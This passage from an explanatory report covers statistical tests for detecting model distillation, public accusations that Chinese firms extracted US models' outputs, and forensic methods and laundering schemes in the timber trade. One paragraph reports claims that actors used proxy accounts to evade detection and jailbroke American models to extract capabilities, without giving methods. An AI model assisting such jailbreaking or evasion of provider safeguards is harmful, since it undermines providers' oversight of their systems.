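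The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test a very large number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 over a million passages gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Unlike most p-values in this field, this one can be taken almost literally, because if the developer shuffled its data at random, an independently trained model can match the order only by chance, whatever it trained on. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also revealed an error in Pythia's public documentation. One model is listed as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities match the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

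These experiments mainly covered fine-tuned copies, so it is unclear whether the order would survive in a student trained only on written answers. A related test might help an examiner who has Developer B's training files find out whether the teacher wrote them. Developer A would retrain copies of its model on the last part of its data in a different order, then check whether the text in those files is more probable under the original than under the copies. With versions of OLMo that already differed in this way, 640 tokens of text gave median p-values of 0.006 for a small model and 0.001 for a larger one. Retraining a very large model would be expensive.

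Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, identified the teachers of image models using the student's weights and ordinary customer access to the candidate teachers. For image classifiers, they generated pictures that the student classified with confidence, then looked for the teacher whose outputs were most similar to the student's. With 100 pictures, this identified the right teacher among three candidates 75% to 79% of the time on ImageNet, a standard image collection. For models that turn text into images, they compared the images that student and teacher produced from an empty prompt and the same starting noise. With at least 50 images, this identified the teacher of all ten public students they tested. The classifier test can fail when the student learned more from ordinary labels than from its teacher. The team left language models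 to future work.

TrainProVe (2025) tests whether someone trained a model on images from a particular generator. As Rawat and colleagues summarise it, the method trains "shadow" models for comparison and checks whether the suspect model generalises in the same way. For models that handle both images and text, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, reverse the usual direction and measure how confidently the suspected teacher predicts the student's answers. They also compare the result with reference models, because any two models can agree on a simple question. This comparison probably matters, since when Rawat and colleagues scored language models in the reverse direction without a reference, the method worked for students of Llama but mostly failed for the others.

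### What public accusations have rested on

Distillation is often legitimate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that major companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The disputes involve companies accused of breaking a provider's terms to train a competing model. So far, public accusations have relied mainly on the provider's records of who sent which requests, rather than on tests of the finished model.

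In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to PC Gamer. Rawat and colleagues cite Anthropic's account as an example of detecting such attacks from request metadata, IP address links and other signs of shared infrastructure. According to Just Security, the campaigns disclosed that month relied on fraudulent accounts and infrastructure built to evade detection. OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a memo to a congressional committee. Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to that committee quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek and others used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

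The White House then took up the accusation in an April memo, saying that actors based mostly in China had used proxy accounts to avoid detection and had jailbroken American models to extract their capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory's summary, the companies allegedly got access through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Software allegedly switched to another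 route when a provider blocked one. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models. CyberScoop reports that the agencies see the scale of the requests as a sign that distillation is a critical part of Chinese industrial policy.

Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had also defended distillation itself, calling it a standard technique in talks in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors in those companies' progress, whereas an American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap.

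Request logs can be strong evidence that someone collected a model's answers in bulk. They are weaker evidence of who did it, especially if the requests passed through resellers, and they don't record how the answers were later used. A company might use millions of answers to evaluate its own products or to run a service for its customers. Requests designed to draw out a model's reasoning on a wide range of problems are harder to explain that way, but they still don't prove that anyone trained a model on the answers. The provider also holds the logs and is usually the accuser, so outsiders have to trust its account or get access to the logs.

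Tests on the finished model could help show whether it was trained on a provider's answers. The special characters in DeepSeek-R1 fit the claim that it learned from OpenAI's models, but the poor reference model leaves real doubt. DeepSeek could also have obtained o1's answers through public datasets. A provider with complete logs could run a better test because it knows which answers it sold to the suspicious accounts. It can have the same version of its model answer the same questions again and keep the new answers private as a fair comparison. If the student predicts the sold answers better than the private ones, averaged over many thousands of pairs, public datasets and a shared writing style become unlikely explanations. The test needs token probabilities from the student, which anyone can calculate for a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1.

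Logs would help the newspaper much less. Developer A's logs would show which answers Developer B bought, but they would contain nothing about the archive, which Developer A had paraphrased before it had any customers.

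## Forensic tests of timber origin, and what processing destroys

Timber laboratories also have to identify the source of a product after processing has removed its most recognisable features. A botanist can identify a tree by its leaves, flowers and fruit, but a board has none of these, and papermaking also breaks up the wood. According to *Forensic timber identification*, investigators usually start by asking which species or genus (a group of related species) the wood belongs to, then often ask which region it came from, and sometimes its age or which individual tree it came from. The region matters because a species may be legal to cut in one country and protected in another.

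| Method | What it reads | What it can usually establish | What processing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood anatomy | Shape and arrangement of cells | Genus | Chipping and pulping destroy the arrangement but leave single cells |
| DNA | Genetic code | Species, sometimes region or individual tree | Heat, chemicals and age break DNA into short fragments |
| Mass spectrometry | Chemical compounds in the wood | Species | Contamination and mixing obscure the pattern |
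| Stable isotopes and trace elements | Effects of local climate, water and soil | Region | Mixing averages wood from different places |

All four methods compare the product with a reference collection of samples whose species or origin is known. Preferred by Nature (2017), a non-profit that works on responsible sourcing, warns that the results also depend on the number of samples and the quality of the laboratory.

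### Wood anatomy

An anatomist can usually identify the genus of a piece of wood by cutting a thin section and comparing its cells under a microscope with reference samples. *Tracing the world's timber* (Low, Schmitz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the methods available for 322 species and genera that are especially vulnerable to illegal logging. Anatomical descriptions existed for all but one of them, but anatomy could reliably identify only 12% to species. Anatomy is also little help in working out where a tree grew, unless the species grows in only one area.

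Anatomy survives processing better than the other signals. Peeling a log into veneer leaves enough cell structure for an anatomist to identify the wood in each layer of a plywood panel. This can be a lot of work. Preferred by Nature reports that experts at Germany's Thünen Institute found 14 timber species in the 21 layers of one sample.

Chipboard, fibreboard and paper are harder to identify because their cells are no longer in their original arrangement. *Expertise center for forensic wood research* (Monnoye, De Ridder et al., 2025) describes how ENFORCE, a Belgian forensic wood laboratory, separates such products into single cells and examines them at high magnification. Some features that identify solid wood are useless at this scale, so the anatomist has to examine each cell in more detail. Even so, ENFORCE (2026) considers anatomy the best method for plywood, boards and paper, because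 contamination doesn't affect it.

### DNA

DNA can distinguish species that look identical under a microscope, but most of the cells in a trunk are dead by the time a logger fells the tree, and their DNA has started to break down. Finkeldey, Leinemann and Gailing (2009), in *Molecular genetic tools to infer the origin of forest plants and wood*, explain that overheating can destroy the DNA, and that fungi and microbes add their own. Compounds in the wood can also block the reaction that laboratories use to make enough copies of the DNA to read.

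Short DNA fragments are the most likely to survive. DNA from plastids, small structures within plant cells, is also among the most likely to survive because each cell contains many copies of it. In most broadleaved trees, plastid DNA spreads only through seeds, which usually travel less far than pollen, so this DNA tends to differ between regions. DNA from the cell nucleus spreads through pollen as well. It varies greatly between individual trees but often little between forests, which makes it better for matching a board to a known stump than for finding where an unknown tree grew.

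Rachmayanti, Leinemann and colleagues (2009), in *DNA From Processed and Unprocessed Wood*, tested 406 wood samples, mostly from a family of tropical Asian trees. Of the 332 samples from that family, 181 came from forests or plantations and 151 from German wood businesses. They successfully copied DNA 75.7% of the time on average, with lower rates for processed wood and long fragments. Even a successfully copied fragment may not contain enough information to identify the species or region.

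Other experiments have had very different success rates:

- *Leveraging target enrichment and genome skimming (Hyb‐Seq) of herbarium collections* reports readable DNA from six of ten samples of sapwood, the outer part of the trunk, and four of nine samples of heartwood, the older wood inside it. Two of the six species failed completely.
- *DNA of centuries-old timber can reveal its origin* describes copying DNA from 13 heartwood samples, half of those tested. Researchers could identify the genetic type, which they needed for tracing the wood, in only four.
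- In *Comparison of DNA extraction methods on CITES-listed timber species*, the best of three extraction methods worked on every sample of the three tropical genera tested.

The species and the extraction method clearly matter a great deal, so there is no single success rate for processed wood.

Schröder and Blanc-Jolivet (2022), in *Tracking down the species and origin of wood with genetic methods*, report that the Thünen Institute can extract and analyse DNA from plywood, veneer, chipboard and even wood pellets. But particleboard often contains several species, and each may contribute only a little badly degraded DNA. The Thünen Institute's project description, *Wood-DNA-Barcoding*, says it is very difficult to detect illegally logged wood in such boards with existing methods. The project set out to identify the genera and species in a board, which is easier than tracing each chip's origin.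 Pulping combines heat with strong chemicals, so paper should be even harder to trace.

### Mass spectrometry

A mass spectrometer can often identify the species after anatomy has identified the genus. ENFORCE blows a jet of hot, electrically charged helium over a sliver of wood, which releases some of the wood's chemical compounds into the machine. The machine records them as a pattern of peaks, which the laboratory compares with more than 13,000 others in a database. In one case, microscopy placed a sample in the tropical genus *Afzelia*, and the spectrometer identified it as *Afzelia bipindensis*.

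Monnoye and colleagues found that the spectrometer confirmed or improved the anatomical result in 61% of the cases where they could use it, which included samples of solid wood and veneer. Its accuracy depends on how similar the candidate species are. Low and colleagues cite studies with accuracies from about 50% to 100%.

Chemical tests may also work on some paper. *Identification of tropical wood species in paper*, by Flaig, Berger and colleagues, describes a test that heats a paper sample and analyses the compounds it gives off for substances that mark particular tropical hardwoods. Pulping apparently leaves enough of these substances to detect. The team developed the test because laboratories had few ways to check an identification based on wood anatomy in pulp or paper.

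### Isotopes and trace elements

Isotopes are forms of the same element with different masses. A tree takes up hydrogen and oxygen from soil water, and the ratio of heavy to light isotopes in rainwater changes with latitude and distance from the sea. The tree also absorbs small amounts of elements such as strontium and zinc from the soil. The chemical makeup of the wood therefore reflects where the tree grew.

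Drying and grinding don't destroy the trace-element record, and laboratories do both before measuring it. Glue is more of a problem because it can add elements that didn't come from the tree. The laboratory therefore needs a piece of wood free of glue, which is easier to get from a thick layer of plywood than from fibreboard.

Mixing wood from different regions can make the result misleading. Suppose a fibreboard contains equal amounts of wood from two regions with oxygen isotope values of 24 and 28. A ground sample of the board would have a value of about 26, which might match a third region where none of the wood grew. The laboratory would need to separate the particles and test each one, but they may be too small for that.

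### How a laboratory tests a declared origin

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU and the UK banned direct imports of Russian and Belarusian wood, which gave traders a reason to declare a false origin. In *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024) built a test of declared origins using 929 reference samples of birch, beech, pine and oak from 12 countries in eastern and northern Europe. Only 24 of the samples, all birch, came from Russia.

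For nearly all the samples, collectors had taken wood from three trees within 50 km of each other, then moved 100 to 250 km and repeated the process. The laboratory measured isotope ratios for five elements and the levels of 17 trace elements. The team dropped three elements with too much missing data, which left 20 values per sample.

No one can sample every forest, so the team used Gaussian process regression to estimate the values in between. This method assumes that nearby places have similar values. For each point on a grid with a spacing of about 25 km, it gives an expected value and a standard deviation, which is larger where there are few reference samples. To test a piece of wood against a location x, the examiner calculates

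S(x) = Σ [ (measured value − expected value at x) ÷ standard deviation at x ]²

The sum covers all 20 measurements. A large S means the wood matches that location poorly, and a chi-squared test converts S into a p-value. The examiner repeats this for every location in the declared country and rejects the declaration if the highest p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose there are only two measurements and two possible locations. At the first location, the wood is 2 standard deviations from the expected value on one measurement and 3 on the other, so S is 4 + 9 = 13 and the p-value is 0.0015. At the second location, the wood is 1 and 2 standard deviations away, so S is 1 + 4 = 5 and the p-value is 0.08. The examiner can't reject the declaration, because the wood could have come from the second location.

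This makes false accusations less likely, but it also means that a large country is harder to rule out than a small plot. Mortier and colleagues tested the method on birch, using reference samples they had held back:

| Declared origin | False declarations rejected |
|---|---|
| Country | 40% |
| Region within a country | 52% |
| Plot of 0.25° by 0.25° | 60% |

True declarations passed 96% of the time for countries and 90% for plots. If a declaration has a 50% chance of being false before the test, a rejection raises that chance to 91% for a country and 86% for a plot. The examiner therefore catches more false declarations when they are more precise, but each rejection is slightly weaker evidence. When a country declaration passes, the chance that it is false falls only from 50% to 38%.

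Results varied widely between countries. The test was good at rejecting Russian wood declared as Slovak, but poor at rejecting Ukrainian wood declared as Romanian, because neighbouring countries have similar climates and soils. For Russian birch in general, it rejected 59% of false country declarations and 82% of false plot declarations. It also rejected more false declarations when the declared region contained reference samples. A trader who knew which regions were poorly sampled could falsely declare one of them as the wood's origin and be less likely to get caught.

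Mortier and colleagues also used the model to estimate where wood came from without a declared origin. The average error ranged from 179 km for beech to 229 km for birch. Combining isotopes with trace elements reduced the error for all four genera, though it didn't improve the test of declared origins overall. The model also gives a region that should contain the true location 95% of the time. For birch, this region averaged about 333,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Finland, and contained the true location 92% of the time. For pine, it did so only 84% of the time, so the model was overconfident.

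The model can assign timber only to locations within 300 km of a reference sample, so it would place a log from Siberia somewhere in the sampled area. Similarly, a test to identify a distilled model's teacher will pick the wrong one if the real teacher isn't among the candidates. Mortier and colleagues call for more reference samples from sanctioned areas, including central and eastern Russia.

All of these results are for reference wood, not finished products. The laboratory ground many growth rings together, whereas a sheet of veneer may contain only a few. Earlier research found that lead and zinc levels vary across a beech trunk, so veneer from one part of a log could differ from the tree's average.

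### Combining methods

A tree's DNA depends on how its species spread, while its isotopes and trace elements depend on where it grew, so one method may work where another fails. *Combined genetic and chemical methods boost the precision of tracing illegal timber* (Boeschoten, Meyer-Sand and colleagues, 2025) tested this on azobé, a dense tropical wood, from 13 sites in Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of the Congo.

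| Method | Correct site | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 46% | 62% |
| Isotopes | 41% | 50% |
| Trace elements | 73% | 81% |
| All three | 87% | 94% |

The methods also made different kinds of error. DNA analysis often gave the wrong site, but never one more than 500 km away, while trace-element analysis was usually right but sometimes off by up to 1,000 km. The combination correctly identified the origin of every tree from two sites where no single method worked well.

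These accuracies are much higher than those of Mortier and colleagues, but the task was easier because the model chose among 13 known sites instead of searching a continuous map. In a separate exercise with 41 trees, the combined method confirmed the true origin 88% of the time. The samples came directly from trees, so it is unclear how well the method would work on plywood, where the DNA might be missing.

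### A seizure of plywood in Belgium

Belgium's environment department seized a large volume of plywood in an investigation into illegal Russian imports, according to ENFORCE's *Origin detection of illegal Russian timber imports* (March 2024). In such cases, ENFORCE identifies the species and prepares the samples. A commercial laboratory then measures the isotopes, and World Forest ID, a non-profit that collects wood samples with recorded locations, compares the results with its database.

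The panel that ENFORCE pictured has 13 layers. The layers may come from different trees in different countries, so each one needs its own test. Suppose a laboratory tests three layers of a birch panel declared as Latvian and gets these invented p-values:

| Possible origin | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Belarus | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Russia | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

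Layer 1 could be Latvian, but layers 2 and 3 probably aren't, so the declaration for the whole panel is probably false. Layer 2 could be from Belarus or Russia. Of the three countries in the table, Russia is the only one the test doesn't rule out for layer 3 (p = 0.20), but a country outside the table might fit equally well.

Testing more layers also increases the risk of a false accusation. At a 5% false positive rate per layer, and if errors in different layers are independent, an honest 13-layer panel has a 49% chance of failing in at least one layer. To keep the whole panel's risk at about 5%, the examiner would need a threshold of about 0.004 per layer. With three layers, 0.017 is enough, and layers 2 and 3 would still fail.

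These tests may be enough to show that the declaration is false, but proving that the wood is Russian would usually take other evidence, such as shipping records. Investigators have used these tests on a fairly large scale. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, reports that World Forest ID and a German laboratory helped detect 261 tons of sanctioned Russian timber entering Belgium in 2024.

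### What tests of products on the market have found

In 2025, World Forest ID published tests of birch products sold in the UK. Woodsure's *Smuggled wood finds its way into the UK from Russia and Belarus* (2025) reports that 24 of 52 samples (46%) did not match their declared origins, which included Ukraine, Poland, Estonia and Latvia. All 52 carried the label of FSC or PEFC, the two main schemes that certify wood as responsibly produced. The test couldn't identify the true country, but the researchers considered Russia and Belarus the only plausible sources.

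False positives are unlikely to explain this result. If the test wrongly rejected 5% of true declarations, it would flag only two or three of 52 correctly declared samples. The test was probably also better than the average that Mortier and colleagues reported for birch, because a test that rejects 40% of false country declarations would flag only about 21 of 52 samples even if every declaration were false. More reference samples or more precise declarations might explain the difference.

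The 46% is a poor estimate for the whole market, though. Even if the 52 samples were selected at random, the true share could be from about 33% to 59%. PEFC pointed out that only 14% of the mismatched samples carried its label, and warned against generalising from a small study. The Guardian reported that FSC had partly funded the research. FSC (2025) acknowledged "troubling evidence" of incorrect declarations and noted that the data were anonymised, which makes it harder to link the results to particular companies.

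FSC later checked the 2023 transaction records of 665 companies that traded certified birch panels. According to Global Wood Markets Info, FSC found no evidence that Russian birch had entered certified supply chains after April 2022, when it suspended certification in Russia. This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory results, because a buyer's and a seller's records can agree even if someone has swapped the wood.

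A well-known American study found an even higher failure rate, but it tested claims about species and product type rather than origin. Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues (2019), in *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products exceeds U.S. forensic wood science*, bought 73 products from major retailers, including furniture, tools and musical instruments, and examined 183 pieces of wood from them under a microscope. At least one claim was wrong for 45 of the products, or 62%. The species was wrong for 40 products and the product type for 15, with ten wrong on both. Products with the wrong type were typically veneer over another material, sold as solid wood.

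The team chose products whose labels suggested high-risk woods, so the 62% doesn't apply to all wooden goods. The team thought about 20% of the wrong species claims could be honest mistakes, such as confusing two trees that a logger can tell apart only when they flower.

The Thünen Institute uses DNA to test where timber comes from, and Schröder and Blanc-Jolivet report that the declared region is wrong in about 20% of cases. Products sent to a laboratory may be more suspect than average, so this figure may not apply to the wider market.

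### Cost, capacity and use in court

FSC gives typical prices of $100 per component for anatomical tests and $600 to $800 for isotope tests. If each layer of a 13-layer panel counted as a component, anatomical tests would cost $1,300 and isotope tests $7,800 to $10,400, far more than the panel is worth. An inspector would therefore probably test a few layers from a large shipment and accept the risk of missing some illegal wood. Some laboratories charge much less, such as Indonesia's forestry ministry, which charges about $15 per sample for anatomical tests, according to the World Resources Institute.

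Gaps in reference collections are a bigger obstacle than price for many species. Low and colleagues found published origin data for only 24% of their 322 priority species and genera, nearly all of it genetic. They estimated that covering the rest would take about 27 years at the current rate. They searched in 2021, but the more recent *Geographical Authentication of Aquilaria sinensis* still says that origin data are available for only a small proportion of priority timbers.

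An origin test needs many samples of the same species from precisely recorded places, so a large wood collection may not be enough. A museum collection built to show the variety of species may have only a few samples of each. Indonesia has the largest collection in the world, with more than 200,000 specimens, but has DNA and isotope data across its territory for only a few high-risk species.

There are also too few experts. In the American study, 13 survey respondents said they identified about 830 specimens a year between them. Wiedenhoeft and colleagues estimated that they could perhaps manage 2,500, enough for about 1,000 products, or about 0.001% of the more than 93 million pieces of wooden furniture the US imported in 2017. In Belgium, ENFORCE's caseload rose from 16 in 2022 to 227 in 2025, which is still very few for a country with a major timber port.

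Experts also vary in accuracy. Nine respondents to the American survey agreed to take a test with 55 specimens, but only five laboratories reported results. The best identified 76% of the full set correctly. The worst identified 6%, partly because it attempted only ten specimens. The other four averaged 81% on the American woods they attempted and 52% on the foreign ones. Real cases would probably be harder, because the laboratories could skip test specimens they didn't recognise.

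A court may want proof that both the method and the laboratory are reliable. Low and colleagues found no study that had developed an origin test for any of the priority timbers to the standard required for forensic evidence. In Indonesia, enforcement agencies say they will trust only accredited laboratories, and accreditation can take a year or more. Until a laboratory is accredited, a defendant can challenge its results in court even if the science is sound. The defence may also find it hard to examine the reference data. Mortier and colleagues describe their isotope and trace-element data as sensitive and share them only on request.

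Boeschoten and colleagues aim for tests that are more than 90% accurate at distances under 100 km, but they note that a less accurate test may be enough if investigators already have a strong case from other evidence.

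## How timber is laundered through mills and paperwork

Origin tests examine the wood, but most buyers and customs officers see only the papers that come with it. Traders launder timber by pairing illegal wood with papers that describe legal wood. They do this in four main ways, and can combine several in one shipment.

### Mixing logs at a mill

A sawmill can buy licensed and unlicensed logs and saw them together. Nobody can then tell by looking which board came from which log, but an inspector can still check whether the logs the mill declared could have produced all the wood that left it. This check is called volume reconciliation.

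Part of every log ends up as sawdust and offcuts, so the inspector has to assume a yield. In an invented example, a mill declares 1,000 cubic metres of licensed logs and the regulator assumes a yield of 45%, which gives the mill papers for 450 cubic metres of sawn wood. If the mill's true yield is only 35%, the licensed logs produce 350 cubic metres, and the mill has papers to spare:

spare papers = licensed logs × (assumed yield − true yield) = 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 100 cubic metres

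The mill can fill that gap by sawing about 286 cubic metres of unlicensed logs, and the inspector's totals will still match. Lowering the assumed yield to 35% would close the gap, but an honest mill that achieves 45% would then have 100 cubic metres of lawful boards without papers. The regulator could measure each mill's yield instead, but a mill could inflate the result by saving its straightest logs for the day of the visit.

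### Permits for trees that were never cut

A harvest permit typically lets a logger cut and sell a stated volume of certain species. If the logger leaves some of those trees standing, or the forest inventory listed trees that never existed, the unused volume can cover wood from somewhere else. Suppose an inventory lists 20 valuable trees of 5 cubic metres each, but the plot has only eight. The permit covers 100 cubic metres and the plot can supply 40, so the other 60 can be used for wood cut in a nature reserve. Every later document can be genuine, so an inspector may have to visit the plot and count the stumps to find the fraud.

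Traders can also claim one real harvest several times. In *European Commission Regulation Imposes High Import Duties on Chinese Hardwood Plywood* (2025), the Latvian plywood maker Latvijas Finieris says it found three separate cases in which due-diligence papers traced birch to the same logging site in Latvia, and that the total volume claimed was out of proportion to the size of the harvest. The company competes with the importers it accuses and doesn't name them. But the example shows why this fraud is hard for a buyer to notice. Each buyer sees only its own papers, and finding the fraud requires adding up all the claims on the site.

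### Processing in a third country

Processing can give wood a new legal origin without anyone lying. The German government explained the rule in a written answer to the Bundestag, *Umgehung von Russland- und Belarus-Sanktionen durch Holz- und Holzproduktimporte über Drittstaaten* (2026). Under EU sanctions, Russian wood counts as a product of another country if a properly equipped business there substantially processes it for a sound economic reason, and the processingLeads to a new product or is an important stage of manufacture. Plywood that a Turkish factory makes from Russian veneer can therefore count as Turkish, although a separate EU timber law should still keep it out of the EU.

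Australia has a similar dispute. According to Forest Trends' *Russian Federation*, a digest of timber news, a forest industry representative told senators that Chinese mills cut up Russian logs and glue the pieces into structural beams, which then lawfully enter Australia as Chinese products. The Australian importers' federation replied that there was no evidence its members imported Russian fibre, and that most of these beams came from plantation species.

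This route becomes laundering when the processing is trivial or never happened. Sanding and trimming a finished panel, for instance, doesn't change its origin. Small changes can also move a product into another customs category. According to Latvijas Finieris, Chinese exporters covered hardwood plywood with softwood layers so thin they could peel off, to avoid duties on hardwood.

### Relabelling finished goods

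The simplest method is to repack finished goods and replace their papers. The investigative non-profit Earthsight recorded several offers to do this while posing as a plywood buyer. Its report *Blood-stained birch* (2025) describes a video from the Chinese company Linyi Camel that showed new stickers being put on each sheet of Russian plywood at a Romanian client's request. Another Chinese company, Tianma Lvjian, offered to add a claim of FSC certification for €50 per cubic metre.

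Some traders use genuine certificates for the wrong goods. Two exporters told the European Commission that people traded Kazakh certificates of origin and misused them for Russian plywood, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1287* (2024). Reporters also found Kyrgyz and Belarusian companies offering false papers for banned Belarusian wood, according to Forest Trends.

### Russian birch plywood in the trade figures

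Birch plywood is a strong panel used in construction, kitchens and furniture. Russia supplied about half of the EU's birch plywood in 2021. That November, the EU imposed anti-dumping duties of 14.4% to 15.8% on Russian imports to offset unfairly low prices. The EU's wartime ban on Russian and Belarusian wood took effect on 10 July 2022.

The European Commission later published figures that show how trade in birch plywood changed, in cubic metres:

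| Route | 2021 | 2022 | July 2022 to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to EU | 959,000 | 503,140 | 51,398 |
| Kazakhstan to EU | 0 | 29,225 | 97,068 |
| Turkey to EU | 1,536 | 15,619 | 33,832 |
| Russia to Kazakhstan | 0 | 171,277 | 275,899 |
| Russia to Turkey | 21,620 | 60,231 | 120,073 |

A group of EU plywood producers asked the Commission to investigate in July 2023. The Commission reconciled volumes for whole countries, comparing how much birch plywood each made with how much reached the EU from it. It estimated that Kazakhstan made around 69,000 cubic metres in the year to June 2023, and Turkey 17,000 to 20,000. Even if both countries had sent everything they made to the EU, at least 28,000 cubic metres of the plywood that arrived from Kazakhstan, and about 14,000 from Turkey, must have come from somewhere else.

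The true amounts were probably higher, because local buyers need plywood too and some local mills used Russian logs and veneer. But a laundered shipment can't be identified from national totals. Kazakhstan imported nearly three times as much Russian birch plywood as it sent to the EU, so a Kazakh company that says it sold its Russian panels at home could be telling the truth.

### What inspectors found

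The Commission had better evidence about individual companies. Importers and traders had sent emails and price offers that pointed to Russian plywood, and officials visited four producers that had asked for exemptions from the duties. They visited three in Kazakhstan:

- Favorit made its own plywood but also bought Russian plywood, in a quantity close to what it exported to the EU. It had no records of stock movements in its warehouses. At one of them, it told officials that the only employee knew which panels to load.
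- Semipalatinsk Wood Processing had reported that none of its pressed wood, its main input, was Russian. Officials found that one supplier's was, and couldn't establish the origin of wood from the largest supplier. The company said its processing added 47% to the manufacturing cost, but the Commission calculated less than 1%.
- Severnyi Fanernyi Kombinat (SFK) hadn't declared that one of its Russian log suppliers was a related company. Three of the eight log invoices that officials examined also gave the wrong origin.

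The companies disputed the conclusions. Favorit said it was a small business, that Kazakh law didn't require it to have financial statements, and that it had shown it sent no Russian plywood to the EU. Semipalatinsk said its Kazakh suppliers had no legal duty to document origin. SFK called its failure to declare the related company a clerical error and said the origin was correct for 93% of the sampled volume.

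Under the anti-dumping rules, the Commission had to show circumvention at the country level, and each company then had to show that it wasn't involved. The Commission decided that none of these three companies had shown this, but it didn't prove that any of them had relabelled a particular Russian panel. In May 2024, it extended the 15.8% duty to birch plywood from Kazakhstan and Turkey. The European Commission (2024) noted that the extension was not formally linked to the sanctions, which national customs authorities enforce.

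### Recordings and leaked files

Earthsight spent nine months investigating who arranged the shipments. It contacted Russian manufacturers while posing as an EU buyer, and several salespeople explained how to evade the sanctions. One from Segezha, Russia's largest logging company, said its plant would use "impersonal labels, impersonal packaging" and a Turkish factory would then provide Turkish papers. A salesperson at Murashinsky Plywood preferred China, where the company's partner had a real production line and could plausibly claim to have made the panels.

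Salespeople may exaggerate to win an order, so internal company files are stronger evidence. Earthsight obtained files from Sveza, the world's largest birch plywood producer, in which staff called the Turkish route "the Oriental Bazaar" and the Chinese one "the Silk Road". A presentation from early 2023 lists 2,200 cubic metres sent to 11 EU clients in late 2022 disguised as Chinese, and another 1,600 through Turkey. Staff expected to ship 53,000 cubic metres by these routes in 2023.

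The files also pointed to a Turkish company, SAABR Global Wood. Earthsight checked Turkish customs records and found no trace of the company before May 2023, when it began importing and exporting birch plywood. All its imports came from Sveza, and its exports closely matched them in volume. Most of the plywood arrived in Turkey with Kazakhstan as its declared origin, even though a Russian company had sent it from Russia. When Earthsight visited the warehouse, it found Russian plywood and no sign of any manufacturing. This is probably the best-documented link in the chain, because the leaked files, the customs data and the visit all support the same account.

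In Kazakhstan, Earthsight used customs records to find Intop Group, a large exporter registered at a residential address. Its chief executive told the undercover buyers that it worked with six Russian and four Belarusian factories and could reload plywood for export immediately. By mid-2024, 19 EU companies had imported more than 600 containers from Intop.

One of Intop's largest customers was the Polish importer Alvi-Bel. Its staff told Earthsight that their plywood came from "this country where birch grows and people speak Russian". They also shared a Polish inspection report from December 2023. The inspectors had checked a set of documents and approved the company's risk assessment, including for a supplier in Kazakhstan.

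Earthsight estimates that 525,522 cubic metres of illegal Russian birch plywood, worth more than €1.5 billion, entered the EU between July 2022 and October 2024. To estimate the volume, it assumed that all the additional imports from China, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Georgia after the ban were Russian. That is plausible for most of the increase, but some could have been lawfully produced. It based the value on retail prices of about €2,850 per cubic metre, which are far above what exporters receive. Russian plywood arriving in Turkey in August 2026 cost an average of $615 per cubic metre, according to Forest Trends. At that price, the whole volume would be worth about $320 million.

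Laboratory tests seem to have played little part in exposing these companies, although separate tests show that mislabelled wood reaches buyers. In 2025, the Australian laboratory company Source Certain reported results for more than 3,000 samples from the British construction sector. Forest Trends says that over 10% did not match the suppliers' claims, and that Source Certain traced three-quarters of those with a false origin to Russia. Even when a test contradicts a label, it can't identify who changed it.

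### What the companies said

Plyterra, Murashinsky and Krasnyi Yakor, three of the Russian manufacturers in Earthsight's recordings, denied wrongdoing. Murashinsky said it wasn't aware of any resale to the EU and couldn't "track the fate of our products for each buyer". Krasnyi Yakor said its contracts prohibited re-export. Segezha and Sveza did not respond. Intop denied laundering and said it sold finished Russian plywood only in Kazakhstan. SAABR said it was "not a conduit for illicit trade" and blamed competitors for the allegations.

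Tianma Lvjian gave the most testable answer. It said the Russian panels in its warehouse were for sale only in China and other countries outside the EU, and that the panels it sent to the EU had birch faces over poplar and eucalyptus cores. The Russian panels are birch throughout. A wood anatomist could therefore check this claim by examining the inner layers of a few imported panels, without finding out where the trees grew.

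The Spanish company Forest Trafic received 56 containers from Tianma between June and September 2024. It told Earthsight that Spanish authorities had approved its checks on suppliers. It also produced a certificate in which the inspection company Bureau Veritas found a "negligible risk" of illegal sourcing in Tianma's birch, and it cited Tianma's FSC certification. Forest Trafic acknowledged that none of this ruled out fraud by its supplier, and said it would end the relationship if Tianma couldn't refute the findings. Earthsight found no evidence that Forest Trafic or the other manufacturers it identified as buyers knew they were getting Russian wood.

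Earthsight argues that certification can't be trusted here, because several companies that offered Russian plywood held FSC certificates. It notes that Intop lost its certificate in December 2023, but FSC did not publish the reason. FSC's own check of 2023 transactions found no sign of Russian birch. Earthsight's report includes no reply from FSC or Bureau Veritas.

### Enforcement and the trade in 2026

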